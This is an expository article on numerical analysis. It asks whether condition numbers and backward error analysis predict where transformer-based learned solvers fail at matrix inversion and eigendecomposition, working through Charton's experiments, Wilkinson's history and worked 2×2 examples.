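# Predicting where learned solvers fail using condition numbers and backward error analysis

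## Condition numbers, backward error and learned solvers

Numerical analysis, the study of algorithms that compute approximate answers to mathematical problems, usually explains errors in those answers using two quantities. The condition number of a problem measures how strongly a small change in its data can change the solution. The backward error of an answer is the smallest change to the data that would make the answer exactly right. The product of the two is a rough upper bound on the error in the answer.

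Condition numbers and backward error analysis date from the first years of electronic computing, when the errors they explained came from rounding. Much more recently, researchers have begun to train neural networks to solve the same problems. A learned solver is a network, here usually a transformer (the architecture behind large language models), that has trained on many solved examples and outputs the solution of a new problem directly. Learned solvers are accurate on most inputs that resemble their training examples but badly wrong on some, and a wrong output often looks no different from a right one. If the classical explanation also applied to learned solvers, a user could identify the dangerous inputs in advance from the mathematics of the problem alone.

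### Forward error, backward error and the residual

The standard test case is a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a square matrix of known coefficients, b is a list of known right-hand sides, and x is the list of unknowns. If a solver returns x̂ instead of the true x, the forward error is the distance between the two relative to the size of x, ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. This is the error users care about, but nobody can compute it without already knowing x, as *Towards Universal Convergence of Backward Error in Linear System Solvers* (Dereziński, Nakatsukasa and Rebrova, 2026) points out.

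For the backward error, leave the answer alone and alter the problem. The backward error η is the smallest number ε for which some altered system

(A + ΔA) x̂ = b + Δb

holds exactly, with ΔA no larger than ε‖A‖ and Δb no larger than ε‖b‖. (The norm ‖A‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.) An answer with η = 0.001 is the exact answer to a problem within 0.1% of the one posed. If the coefficients came from measurements good to 1%, there is little to complain of. Higham and Higham (1992), in *Backward Error and Condition of Structured Linear Systems*, list this comparison with the uncertainty in the data as one of two uses of backward error; the other is to bound the forward error.

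Unlike the forward error, η is easy to compute. Put the answer back into the equations and see what remains: r = b − Ax̂, the residual. Rearranging the altered system gives ΔA x̂ − Δb = r, so the two alterations together have to make up the residual. The left side can be no longer than η(‖A‖‖x̂‖ + ‖b‖), so η cannot be smaller than the residual divided by that bracket. Rigal and Gaches found alterations that reach this minimum, which settles the formula, as the lecture notes *Backward error and condition number of linear systems of equations* give it:

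η = ‖b − Ax̂‖ / (‖A‖ ‖x̂‖ + ‖b‖)

Every quantity on the right is available once the solver has answered. (Dereziński and colleagues let only A change, which removes ‖b‖ from the denominator and makes η somewhat larger.)

A backward error does not exist for some wrong answers. Nicholas Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* gives the example of the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors, which always has rank one. A computed version with slight errors usually has a higher rank, and then no change to u and v, however large, makes it exact.

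### The error rule

Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, defines the condition number of a problem as the worst magnification of a small relative change in its data. For example, the natural logarithm has condition number 1/|log x| at x, which is very large near x = 1. Increasing x from 1.001 to 1.002, a change of 0.1%, doubles the logarithm.

The condition number of a matrix A is κ = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖, or equivalently the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. These singular values are the greatest and least factors by which A stretches a vector. A matrix with a large κ is called ill-conditioned. It shrinks vectors in some direction almost to zero relative to vectors in other directions, and its inverse magnifies them again.

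The link between the two kinds of error takes three lines. Subtract Ax = b from the altered system to get A(x̂ − x) = Δb − ΔA x̂, and multiply by the inverse:

x̂ − x = A⁻¹(Δb − ΔA x̂)

Now take lengths, using the limits on ΔA and Δb and the fact that ‖b‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖x‖, and divide by ‖x‖:

forward error ≤ κη (1 + ‖x̂‖/‖x‖)

When x̂ and x are of similar size, the bracketed factor is about 2. Numerical analysts usually drop it and say that forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error. The factor is 2 because both A and b may change. *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff* (2014) accordingly puts the condition number of Ax = b between κ and 2κ, and Debian's copy of the manual for LAPACK, the standard library of linear algebra routines, includes the 2 in its error bound.

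### Two answers to one system

For A = [[1, 1], [1, 1.01]] and b = (2, 2.01), the true solution of Ax = b is x = (1, 1). The singular values of A are about 2.005 and 0.005, so its condition number κ is about 402.

If a solver returns (2, 0), the first equation holds exactly, and the second gives 2 instead of 2.01. The residual is (0, 0.01), and the formula gives η ≈ 0.01/6.85 ≈ 0.0015. Raising the lower-left coefficient from 1 to 1.00293 and reducing the last right-hand side from 2.01 to 2.00586 gives a nearby problem that (2, 0) solves exactly. Yet the forward error is 100%, because the distance from (2, 0) to the true solution (1, 1) equals the length of (1, 1). The factor of 2 matters here because this relative error of 1 is above κη ≈ 0.59 but below 2κη ≈ 1.17.

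The rule gives a ceiling, and an answer can fall far below it.

| Answer | Length of residual | Backward error | Forward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.0100 | 0.0015 | 100% |
| (1.0035, 1.0035) | 0.0099 | 0.0017 | 0.35% |

The better answer has a slightly larger backward error than the other, but the two errors point in different directions. Raising both unknowns together changes the sums in both equations, so even a small error leaves a visible residual. When one unknown rises and the other falls, the changes nearly cancel, and a huge error leaves almost no residual. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) concludes more generally that a small residual need not mean a small error when A is ill-conditioned.

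If the residual pointed in a random direction in this example, the forward error would be at least a tenth of its worst value about 94% of the time. But the residuals of a network trained on a particular family of problems may not point in random directions.

### Backward stability, and where the idea came from

A solver is backward stable if its backward error is near rounding level on every input. *BEAN* (Kellison, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the computed answer exactly solving a problem that differs from the original by at most a small multiple of the unit roundoff, which is the largest relative error made in rounding one number (2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶, in ordinary double precision). For linear systems, *Stable algorithms for general linear systems by preconditioning the normal equations* (2025) also requires the product of κ, the unit roundoff and a modest constant to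 be below 1. Almost every routine in LAPACK is backward stable, according to Netlib's *Standard Error Analysis*. Successful tests cannot establish backward stability, which has to be proved for every input.

James Wilkinson, who did most to build the theory, met the phenomenon before there was an explanation for it. In *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst* (Wilkinson, 1970), he recalled a wartime job of solving twelve linear equations on a desk calculator. He used Gaussian elimination, which removes the unknowns one at a time, and carried ten decimals. The coefficients began near 1, but the last unknown's coefficient in the final equation was about 0.00004. It had lost so many leading figures that he expected at most six correct figures in the answer. When he substituted his solution into the original equations, the two sides agreed to ten figures in all twelve.

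After the war Wilkinson joined the National Physical Laboratory, where people were pessimistic about Gaussian elimination. Published bounds on its error grew like 4ⁿ for n equations. For eighteen equations that is a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁰, enough to wipe out every correct digit in ten-figure arithmetic. Wilkinson, Leslie Fox, E. T. Goodwin and Alan Turing then solved a system of eighteen equations by hand. The residuals were around 10⁻¹⁰, and refining the solution later convinced them that their first answer had been correct to almost six figures.

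The error rule accounts for both episodes. Elimination had produced the exact solution of a system that differed from the given one in about the tenth figure, and a condition number of roughly 10⁴ had amplified that relative difference of 10⁻¹⁰ into an error of 10⁻⁶ in the solution. Hammarling and Higham report that Wilkinson did not see this at once. He first applied backward error analysis to small programs for finding the zeros of polynomials on the Pilot ACE, the laboratory's early computer, and by his own account it did not occur to him to try it on elimination.

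Wilkinson changed his mind because of work on eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which Ax = λx has a nonzero solution x. Hammarling (2019), in *James Hardy Wilkinson*, describes how the Pilot ACE team routinely computed the residuals r = Ax − λx as a check. The residuals stayed remarkably small, even though most people thought the procedure was unstable. If x has length 1, then λ and x are an exact eigenvalue and eigenvector of the matrix A − rxᵀ, so when r is small, the computed λ and x exactly solve a nearby problem. Wilkinson credited a 1947 paper by von Neumann and Goldstine with the first backward analysis.

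### The nearest singular matrix

A singular matrix has no inverse. It maps some nonzero vector to zero, so Ax = b has either no solution or infinitely many. The reciprocal of κ is the relative distance from A to the nearest singular matrix. In the example, 1/κ is about 0.0025, and changing each of the four entries by about that much can make A singular.

The error rule therefore applies only when κη is less than 1. The lecture notes' version of the bound, with equal relative changes in A and b, is 2κη/(1 − κη), which goes to infinity as κη approaches 1. Once η reaches 1/κ, the "nearby problem" that the solver has solved may be singular, so no bound of this kind can hold. A stable routine in double precision reaches that point at κ near 10¹⁶. A solver with a backward error of 1% reaches it at κ = 100, which few numerical analysts would consider a high condition number.

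### How a learned solver works

*Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021) set the pattern for much of the work on learned solvers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs another sequence. Charton therefore wrote each coefficient in scientific notation with three significant digits and split it into tokens. In one of his four encodings, 3.14 is written as 314 × 10⁻² and becomes five tokens: a plus sign, the digits 3, 1 and 4, and an exponent of −2. A 5 × 5 matrix becomes about 125 tokens.

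A random generator produced the training problems, in most experiments drawing matrix entries uniformly between −10 and 10, and NumPy, a conventional numerical package, computed the answers. The network was trained with a cross-entropy loss, which penalised it for assigning a low probability to the correct next token of the answer. The penalty for a wrong last digit is the same whether the network favours a neighbouring digit or a distant one. To score the trained network, Charton generated new random problems and counted an answer as correct if its relative error was below a tolerance τ, usually between 0.5% and 5%. For matrix inversion, the predicted inverse multiplied by the original matrix had to be within τ of the identity matrix. *Int2Int* (2025) packages the same components (tokenizer, data generator, trainer, evaluator) for other researchers to use.

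Algebraformer (Sittoni and Tudisco, 2025) is a later network built for linear systems with κ around 10⁵. It takes in each column of A as a list of real numbers, with one entry of b attached, and returns x in a single pass. Training minimises the squared distance between the output and the known solution, a form of forward error, averaged over the training problems.

Neither procedure bounds the backward error. A solver that scores 99% on ten thousand random matrices still fails on a hundred, and the score doesn't limit how large the error can be on those or on matrices the generator would almost never produce. Even a solver with low accuracy can have such a bound. Dereziński and colleagues prove that Richardson iteration, a simple method from 1911, has a backward error of at most 1/k after k steps on every positive semidefinite system (a symmetric one with no negative eigenvalues), whatever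 its condition number. After a hundred steps the bound is 1%, which is about as coarse as a learned solver.

### The hypothesis and its two requirements

Charton (2022) reported in *What is my math transformer doing?* that the condition number κ of the input matrix predicted most of a transformer's failures at matrix inversion, without the network having to be run. The hypothesis under test is that learned solvers in general fail where the problem is ill-conditioned, so κ can be used to predict their failures.

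A forecast uses only the problem, so it can be made before the solver runs, while a check also uses the solver's answer. κ on its own is a forecast, and the residual and the backward error computed from it are checks. The error rule needs both κ and the backward error, but only κ is available before the solver runs.

A forecast based on κ alone can work only if the solver's backward error η varies much less than κ across the inputs in question. Suppose η is always 0.1% and the tolerance τ is 5%. The answer is safe as long as 2κη stays below τ, which means κ below 25, and failures should begin somewhere above that. If η instead varies between 0.02% and 0.5% from one input to the next, the safe limit on κ varies between 125 and 5, and a matrix with κ = 40 could pass or fail. A backward stable routine comes with a proof that η stays below a fixed level, but for a network this has to be tested,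 and it is most likely to fail on inputs unlike the training examples.

Networks may not behave like imprecise versions of classical solvers. When Sittoni and Tudisco added noise to their test systems, Algebraformer stayed closer to the true solutions than three classical solvers did. A stable solver solves the noisy system it is given, so the noise carries over into its solution, magnified by as much as κ allows. Algebraformer had learned what solutions in that family of systems look like, which neither κ nor η takes into account.

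The forecast also requires a way to obtain κ without solving the problem, which is difficult in linear algebra. According to Netlib, solving Ax = b for a general n × n matrix takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and computing κ exactly takes a further (4/3)n³. LAPACK instead estimates κ with little extra work, using a number of operations proportional to n², and the estimate is very rarely much too low. But the estimate reuses work already done in solving the system, so by the time it is available, the solution could be too.

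Theory suggests that condition numbers are hard to compute whatever software is used. *Smoothed analysis of complex conic condition numbers* records a conjecture that computing a condition number is at least as hard as solving the problem it describes. *Certification of the QR factor R, and of lattice basis reducedness* cites a proof that a certified estimate of ‖A⁻¹‖ is as hard as testing whether the product of two matrices is zero, though randomised estimates may need only about n² operations. For 5 × 5 matrices, all of these computations take negligible time, and small matrices are a good place to test the hypothesis because both κ and the right answer are available.

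Forecasting failure only requires knowing which side of a threshold κ falls on, so an estimate of κ can be enough. For large sparse matrices (mostly zeros), iterative methods can approximate the largest and smallest singular values by repeated multiplication, though the smallest may take many steps to converge. Carson and Chen (2026), in *Estimating Condition Numbers with Graph Neural Networks*, train a network to predict the logarithm of κ from eleven easily computed features of the matrix, such as its norms and the size of its diagonal entries. Once the features are ready, the prediction takes less than a millisecond and involves no solving. But the estimator is itself a learned solver, and its errors carry over into the forecast.

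## Matrix inversion and the condition number threshold

The evidence that κ can predict failures comes mainly from two studies of matrix inversion. Charton posted the first in December 2021 and revised it in November 2022; the second also dates from 2022. In both, a transformer takes a 5 × 5 matrix M and outputs a matrix P that should be its inverse, and a single cut-off on κ separates most successes from most failures. But most of the failed outputs are close to the true inverse and count as failures because of how Charton scored them, which affects what κ predicted.

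### The two experiments

The matrices are random, with entries between −10 and 10 written to three significant digits. Besides the five-token encoding, Charton tried three shorter ones. P1000 uses one token for the sign, one for the three digits and one for the exponent. B1999 merges the sign with the digits, which leaves two tokens, and FP15 encodes the whole number as one token. The solver in the second study took M encoded in FP15 as input and produced P in P1000. It had six encoder layers and one decoder layer.

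An answer passed if its product with M was close enough to the identity matrix I:

‖PM − I‖ / ‖I‖ < τ, with τ = 5%.

The double bars here stand for the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries. The 5 × 5 identity has norm 5, so the absolute values of the 25 entries of the residual, PM − I, may add up to at most 0.25, an average of 0.01 each.

In the first study, 98% of the successes had κ below 51.5 and 98% of the failures had κ above it. For the second, Charton tested a solver on 50,000 new matrices, and it passed on 89.0% of them. The average κ was 15.8 for the successes and 640.5 for the failures. The rule "κ below 62 means success" gave the right forecast for 98.0% of the matrices. Charton's percentages imply roughly these counts:

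| | κ below 62 | κ above 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 44,060 | 440 |
| Failed | 560 | 4,940 |

A forecaster who always predicted success would already be right 89% of the time, so the rule reduces the share of wrong forecasts from 11% to 2%. A matrix above the threshold had about a 92% chance of failure, and a matrix below it about 1.3%. This is a forecast in the strict sense, because κ depends only on M. (For eigenvectors, Charton's corresponding rule needs the solver's output.)

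The average of 640.5 is less informative than the threshold. Singular matrices form a surface in the space of all matrices, and the volume within a distance ε of a surface shrinks only in proportion to ε. The share of random matrices with κ above a large K therefore falls roughly as 1/K, which is too slow for the average of κ to converge as the sample grows. A single matrix with κ = 1,000,000 would have raised the average for the failures by about 180.

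Charton reports the cut-off's accuracy on the same 50,000 matrices that gave the failure statistics. This reuse is unlikely to have inflated the accuracy much for matrices from the same generator, because the rule has only one adjustable number and there are so many cases. Other kinds of matrix may need a different cut-off. A solver trained and tested on symmetric matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues passed only 49% of the time, although three quarters of those matrices had κ below 35.

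### Most of the failures were accurate inverses

Charton also measured the forward error of each answer, ‖P − M⁻¹‖ / ‖M⁻¹‖. It was below 5% for 98.2% of the test matrices and below 25% for 99.6%. The solver failed the residual test on 11% of the matrices, but at least about 84% of those failed answers were within 5% of the true inverse (98.2 − 89.0 = 9.2 of the 11 percentage points).

Charton concludes that when the solver fails, it gives a rough approximation of the right answer rather than hallucinating. The figures support this, and the failures fall into two quite different groups. About 4,600 answers failed the residual test with a forward error under 5%. Up to 900 failed with larger errors, about 200 of them above 25%.

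The 900 matter to anyone who wants the entries of the inverse, but the second study gives no separate κ figures for them. The published totals allow all 900 to have κ above 62, but they also allow all 560 failures below the threshold to be among the 900, in which case the rule would miss more than half of the seriously wrong answers. The 98.0% is the accuracy of a forecast about PM, and it does not show how well κ forecasts large errors in P.

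### Where the threshold comes from

Because M⁻¹M = I, the residual can be rewritten as

PM − I = (P − M⁻¹)M.

The error in the inverse is multiplied by M. Write e for the relative forward error, so that ‖P − M⁻¹‖ = e‖M⁻¹‖, and take norms:

‖PM − I‖ ≤ e ‖M⁻¹‖ ‖M‖ = κe.

Multiplying the first equation by M⁻¹ on the right gives P − M⁻¹ = (PM − I)M⁻¹, and so e ≤ ‖PM − I‖. Together,

e ≤ ‖PM − I‖ ≤ κe.

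The left half implies that a small residual guarantees accuracy. Newman (1974), in *How to Determine the Accuracy of the Output of a Matrix Inversion*, proved a sharper version for checking the output of inversion programs. For an approximate inverse X of A with R = I − AX and ‖R‖ < 1, the error ‖A⁻¹ − X‖ lies between ‖XR‖/(1 + ‖R‖) and ‖XR‖/(1 − ‖R‖).

A solver can have a large residual even when its forward error is small. At κ = 640, a residual of 5% can occur with a forward error as small as 0.008%. To be sure of passing Charton's test on such a matrix, a solver would need more than four correct digits, but its encoding can represent only three.

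This also explains the position of the threshold. If the solver's forward error e is about the same for every matrix, failures can begin once κe reaches τ, that is, at κ = τ/e. Turning this around, the observed thresholds of 62 and 51.5 imply

e ≈ 0.05/62 ≈ 0.08% and e ≈ 0.05/51.5 ≈ 0.10%.

Rounding a number to three significant digits changes it by at most 0.5% if it begins 1.00 and at most 0.05% if it begins 9.99. The average change is about 0.1% for numbers that follow Benford's law. The thresholds are therefore about where they would be if the solver always found the correct inverse and then rounded it to three digits.

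This is an order-of-magnitude argument. The inequalities above use the norm that matches κ as a ratio of singular values. That norm gives the identity size 1, while Charton's entrywise norm gives it size 5. The bound κe is also a worst case, and errors in different entries of P partly cancel when multiplied by M. These differences could plausibly change the implied error by a factor of two or three, which would still leave it within the range of three-digit rounding.

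Adding a fourth digit to the encoding would be an easy way to test this argument. If the network could learn the extra digit, e would fall to about 0.01% and the threshold would rise to about 600. The share of matrices with condition numbers above K falls roughly as 1/K, so the failure rate should drop from 11% to about 1%.

### An accurate inverse with a large residual

A 2 × 2 matrix shows the effect without any network. Take M = [[1.00, 0.97], [0.97, 0.95]]. Its determinant is 0.0091 and its κ is about 416. The exact inverse is

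M⁻¹ = [[104.396, −106.593], [−106.593, 109.890]],

which rounds to P = [[104, −107], [−107, 110]]. The rounded matrix is off by 0.3%. But its product with M is

PM = [[0.21, −0.77], [−0.30, 0.71]].

In Charton's norm, this differs from the identity by 107.5%, more than twenty times the tolerance. Charton trained the solver to reproduce the digits of the correct inverse, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would output this P and fail.

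The backward error is even worse. The determinant of P is 104 × 110 − 107² = −9, whereas the determinant of the true inverse is about +110. P is therefore the exact inverse of −[[12.2, 11.9], [11.9, 11.6]], and the change needed to turn M into that matrix is about thirteen times the size of M.

The table compares this P with two other answers, all measured in Charton's norm. The first also has three-digit entries. The second needs more digits and is the exact inverse of the matrix with 0.95 changed to 0.9501.

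| Answer P | Forward error | PM misses I by | MP misses I by | Backward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[104, −107], [−107, 110]] | 0.3% | 107.5% | 107.5% | 1,320% |
| [[99.9, −102], [−99.9, 103]] | 5.3% | 5.3% | 409% | 4.2% |
| Exact inverse of the nearby matrix | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.003% |

The inverse of the nearby matrix is less accurate than the rounded true inverse, yet it passes easily. All four of its entries are about 1% too small, so its product with M remains close to the identity. Rounding each entry of the true inverse separately does not keep the errors in proportion.

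The matrix [[99.9, −102], [−99.9, 103]] has a residual of 5.3%, just over the tolerance, so three-digit entries do not by themselves force a residual of 107.5%. Its entries are 4% to 6% wrong, and Charton's training penalises such an answer for every wrong token, even though it does better under the scoring rule. The order of multiplication also matters, since this answer would have missed the identity by 409% if Charton had scored MP instead of PM.

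Whether the large residual matters depends on what the inverse is for. Suppose someone uses the rounded P to solve Mx = b. With b = (1, 0), P gives (104, −107), which is accurate to 0.4%. With b = (1.97, 1.92), the true solution is (1, 1), but P gives (−0.56, 0.41). Charton's scoring rule is therefore reasonable for an inverse that will multiply something else, but it is a poor measure of whether the solver has found the inverse.

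### The same effect in conventional arithmetic

This also happens without neural networks. In *Linear Systems in Matlab with Zero Residual*, Rump (2018) describes as well known that an inverse can have a small relative error in every entry and still have a large residual. He gives a 3 × 3 example in double precision with κ near 9 × 10¹⁷. MATLAB's computed inverse had almost no correct digits, with errors of up to 23%, and a residual of 0.26. The true inverse, rounded to the nearest double-precision numbers, was correct to about sixteen digits but had a residual of 23.1.

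The theory behind such examples is older. Du Croz and Higham (1992), in *Stability of Methods for Matrix Inversion*, compared inversion methods to choose one for the LAPACK library. They began with the ideal case where the computed matrix Y is the exact inverse of A + ΔA, and ΔA changes each entry of A by a relative amount of at most ε. Then (A + ΔA)Y = I, so AY − I = −ΔA Y. Entry by entry, the absolute value of this residual is at most ε|A||Y|, where bars denote entrywise absolute values. The same argument bounds YA − I by ε|Y||A|.

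Actual methods fall short of this ideal. Du Croz and Higham showed that most of them guarantee a small residual on only one side, which depends on whether the method solves AX = I or XA = I. None of the methods they considered guarantees that Y is close to the inverse of a matrix near A. In one of their single-precision tests, with κ around 10⁹, a method that solves for one column at a time left a relative residual of 8 × 10⁻⁹ on one side and 8 × 10⁻³ on the other. They had to search carefully for examples this extreme. The ratio between the two residuals cannot exceed κ, which Higham (2002) leaves as an exercise to prove in *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*.

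Charton's test rejects nearly right answers, but solvers for Ax = b typically show the opposite pattern, where a wrong answer passes a residual test. Rump gives a system of two equations with κ near 8 × 10¹⁶ for which MATLAB's 2012a release returned about (1.06, 0.43) × 10⁸, roughly half the true solution of about (2.05, 0.84) × 10⁸. The computed residual was exactly zero, the backward error was about 10⁻¹⁷, and MATLAB gave no warning.

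κ appears in both cases, but it connects different quantities. For a backward stable solver of Ax = b, the backward error is at rounding level and κ limits how much larger the forward error can be. When rounding is the main error in an inverse, the forward error is at rounding level and κ limits how much larger the residual can be. Charton's threshold is therefore weak support for the idea that learned solvers obey the error rule, forward error at most about κ times backward error. What it does support is one of the requirements for any forecast from κ, namely that the solver's own error varies much less than κ does. Here the steady quantity seems to be the forward error, at least for most matrices.

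Higham gives another reason to avoid inverses when solving equations. On fifty systems of 25 equations with κ near 9 × 10⁷, multiplying b by a computed inverse produced backward errors of up to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, while Gaussian elimination produced backward errors of at most 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

### Is the explanation complete?

Charton describes the argument from κ as a complete mathematical explanation of the solver's failures at inversion. According to the first study, ill-conditioned matrices cause trouble for every numerical algorithm, not only the transformer.

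The second claim has some merit. According to Rump, a stable inversion routine with unit roundoff u leaves a residual of about u‖P‖‖M‖, which is roughly κu. Any such routine will therefore start to fail a 5% residual test at some value of κ, which depends on the routine's precision. In double precision that value is about 5 × 10¹⁴, so conventional software has no difficulty with matrices whose κ is 62, 640 or a million. Encoding numbers with more digits might not be enough to raise the threshold of a learned solver. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) found that the squared error of standard transformers on least-squares problems levelled off at a million times machine precision, and traced part of the difficulty to multiplication inside the network.

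κ does not account for every failure of conventional algorithms either. Rump describes a system of 65 equations with κ = 29.5 whose solution is all ones. MATLAB returned −93 for one of the unknowns, again without a warning. The problem was not sensitive, but Gaussian elimination with its usual row exchanges is unstable on this matrix, which is very rare. κ alone also doesn't explain the roughly 560 failures below Charton's threshold, which may likewise come from unusually large solver errors on easy problems.

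Theory guarantees some failures near singular matrices. In *Rethinking Neural-based Matrix Inversion*, Ji, Wu and Xi (2025) consider networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes, where the limit may grow polynomially with the size of the input. They show that most standard components, including attention layers, meet this condition. On a bounded region, the output of such a network is bounded, but the inverse grows without bound near a singular matrix A₀ of rank n − 1, where its size exceeds a constant divided by the distance to A₀. So for any such network and any error level, some invertible matrix in the region produces a larger error.

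The proof concerns matrices arbitrarily close to singular and doesn't establish where errors become unacceptable in practice. It applies only loosely to Charton's solver, which outputs discrete tokens, so a tiny change in the input can switch a token and make the output jump. It also concerns the distance between P and M⁻¹, which was small for most of the failures Charton counted. Ji and colleagues recommend excluding from the training data any matrix within some distance ε of a singular one. That would make a solver's domain explicit, but the user would have to check whether a new matrix belonged to it.

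Later work has studied related problems without repeating Charton's test of κ. Sittoni and Tudisco's Algebraformer network solves Ax = b without inverting A. *Understanding and Relaxing the Limitations of Transformers for Linear Algebra* reports that current transformers interpolate statistically and do poorly on matrices from outside their training distribution. Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia (2026) came closest to Charton's set-up. They trained transformers to compute functions of matrices, such as the exponential and the sign function, with a tolerance of 5%. Their results depended strongly on how numbers were encoded, and different encodings suited different functions. This makes it more plausible that the number encoding in Charton's solver affected its failures, but it doesn't show by how much.

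A simple control would measure the effect of rounding by inverting the same 50,000 matrices in double precision, rounding the entries of each inverse to three digits, and scoring the results with Charton's rule. No network is involved, so every failure would come from the number format and the scoring rule. If the rounded inverses fail on about 11% of the matrices, with a threshold near 62, then rounding explains almost all of Charton's result. If they fail on only 4%, say, then the remaining failures in Charton's result are due to the solver, and the next question is whether κ predicts those.

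Rounding the output to three digits changes each entry by at most 0.5%, so the 1.8% of answers that Charton found to be more than 5% away from the true inverse must contain some other error too.

Part of that could come from the input, because the encoding also rounds M. If P is the exact inverse of the rounded matrix M + ΔM, then PM − I = −PΔM, and the residual can again reach κ times the relative rounding error. Unlike output rounding, input rounding can also raise the forward error to about κ times the rounding error. The control should therefore include a second run where conventional software inverts the three-digit version of M and the result is scored against the original M. The file with the 50,000 inversion cases is available, and *rahul3/LAWT*, a copy of Charton's code on GitHub, gives its location and includes a notebook for reading it.

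## Eigenvalues and eigenvectors: sensitivity to gaps

The κ that separated Charton's successes from his failures at inversion describes how hard a matrix is to invert. Other problems involving the same matrix have their own condition numbers. The diagonal matrix M = diag(1, 1.001) has κ = 1.001, so it is very easy to invert, yet a change of 0.1% can rotate its eigenvectors by 32 degrees. The singular matrix diag(0, 1) has no inverse, but small changes barely move its eigenvectors. According to Netlib, some LAPACK routines for general matrices return separate condition numbers for an eigenvalue and its eigenvector.

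### Weyl's bound and the Davis–Kahan bound

A symmetric n × n matrix M has n real eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular to one another. Suppose M changes to M + E, where E is also symmetric. By Weyl's bound, the kth largest eigenvalue changes by at most ‖E‖, for every k. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of xᵀMx over all vectors x of length 1. Adding E changes each of those values by at most ‖E‖, so their maximum also changes by at most ‖E‖. A similar argument covers the other eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of every symmetric matrix therefore have an absolute condition number of 1.

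Eigenvectors are different. Let v̂ be an eigenvector of M + E with length 1 and eigenvalue λ̂. Then Mv̂ − λ̂v̂ = −Ev̂, which is no longer than ‖E‖. Now split v̂ into components along the eigenvectors of M. The left side multiplies the component along the j-th eigenvector by λⱼ − λ̂. The components that should not be there can therefore be large only if some other λⱼ is close to λ̂. If θ is the angle between v̂ and the eigenvector of M that it should match,

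sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (distance from λ̂ to the nearest other eigenvalue of M).

This is the Davis–Kahan bound for a single eigenvector. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) gives the general version for groups of eigenvectors, which has an extra factor of π/2. The gap must be at least 157 times ‖E‖ for this version to guarantee an error below 0.01.

Both versions use an eigenvalue of the changed matrix, which isn't known in advance. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) gives a bound that needs only the gaps of the original matrix. Tran and Vu use Weyl's bound to get a similar result that is looser by another factor of 2. The smallest gap of M can therefore be used to predict how sensitive its eigenvectors are.

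In the example, E adds 0.001 to each of the two off-diagonal entries of M, so ‖E‖ and the gap are both 0.001. The eigenvalues each move by 0.00062, to about 0.99938 and 1.00162. The eigenvectors turn by an angle θ that satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 0.001/0.001 = 2, so θ is 31.7 degrees, which is within the bound of 38 degrees. With a gap of 1 instead of 0.001, the same E would turn them by only 0.06 degrees.

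The error can be small even when the gap is small. If E had changed only the diagonal entries of M, without making them equal, the eigenvectors would not have turned. Netlib's *Error Bounds for the Symmetric Eigenproblem* gives the example of a 3 × 3 matrix with eigenvalues −0.516, 0.171 and 11.34. The error bounds for the first two eigenvectors are sixteen times the bound for the third, but the actual errors were all about 10⁻⁷.

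### Correct eigenvalues, skewed eigenvectors

Charton trained transformers to diagonalise symmetric matrices, with the same kind of number encoding as for inversion. The solver outputs the eigenvalues, which form a diagonal matrix Λ, and a matrix H whose columns should be the eigenvectors. An answer passes if HᵀMH differs from Λ by less than 5%, relative to the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. Charton tested the first solver below on 50,000 matrices.

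| Solver | Answers that passed | Eigenvalues within 1% | All rows and columns of H within 1% of unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 92.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 5 × 5, half-trained | 70% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| 6 × 6 | 43% | 99.6% | 93.1% |

The eigenvalues were almost always right, even for the solver that failed on most of its matrices. This fits Weyl's bound. However, the 1% tolerance applies to the list of eigenvalues as a whole, so a small eigenvalue could be much less accurate.

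In nearly all the failures, the eigenvectors were not perpendicular to one another. Charton measured the angles between successive rows and between successive columns of H. At least one of these angles differed from a right angle by more than 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) in 90% of the failures, but in only 0.5% of the successes.

The condition number of H measures the same defect. It is 1 when H is orthogonal, meaning that its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. If only two of the columns are skewed, and their dot product is c, then κ(H) = √((1 + c)/(1 − c)). Charton's threshold for success, κ(H) below 1.045, would then correspond to an error of about 2.5 degrees in the angle between the two columns. The average κ(H) among the failures was 1.28, which would correspond to an error of 14 degrees.

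The rule accepted 99.94% of the successes and caught 96.7% of the failures, missing about 130 of the 4,000. Those rates would give an overall accuracy of 99.7%, not the 99.3% that Charton reports. Charton's first study, on 10,000 matrices, put the boundary in nearly the same place, between 1.035 and 1.04.

Unlike the κ used for inversion, κ(H) is computed from the solver's output, so it can check an answer but cannot predict a failure in advance. The check is also limited because it ignores M. A solver that always returned the identity matrix would have κ(H) = 1 every time. The rule works only because Charton's solver seldom makes mistakes that κ(H) does not detect. Charton points out that computing HᵀMH directly takes only a few matrix multiplications.

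Rounding to three digits could explain most of the failures at inversion, but not those at diagonalisation, which come from the network itself. No entry of H exceeds 1 in size, so rounding changes each entry by at most 0.0005. In a 5 × 5 problem, this adds at most about 1.1% to the difference between HᵀMH and Λ. Rounding the eigenvalues can add another 0.5%, and rounding the entries of M another 2.5%. The total is below 5%, so a solver with only rounding errors would pass every time.

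### Structured backward error

Conventional routines also return inaccurate eigenvectors when the gap is small, but these eigenvectors stay perpendicular to working precision, however far they are from the true ones. According to Netlib's *Further Details*, the computed answer is within rounding error of the exact decomposition of a nearby symmetric matrix. Most methods build the eigenvector matrix H as a product of rotations and reflections, which preserve right angles. One LAPACK routine, xSTEIN, occasionally returns eigenvectors that are not perpendicular to working precision when eigenvalues are tightly clustered.

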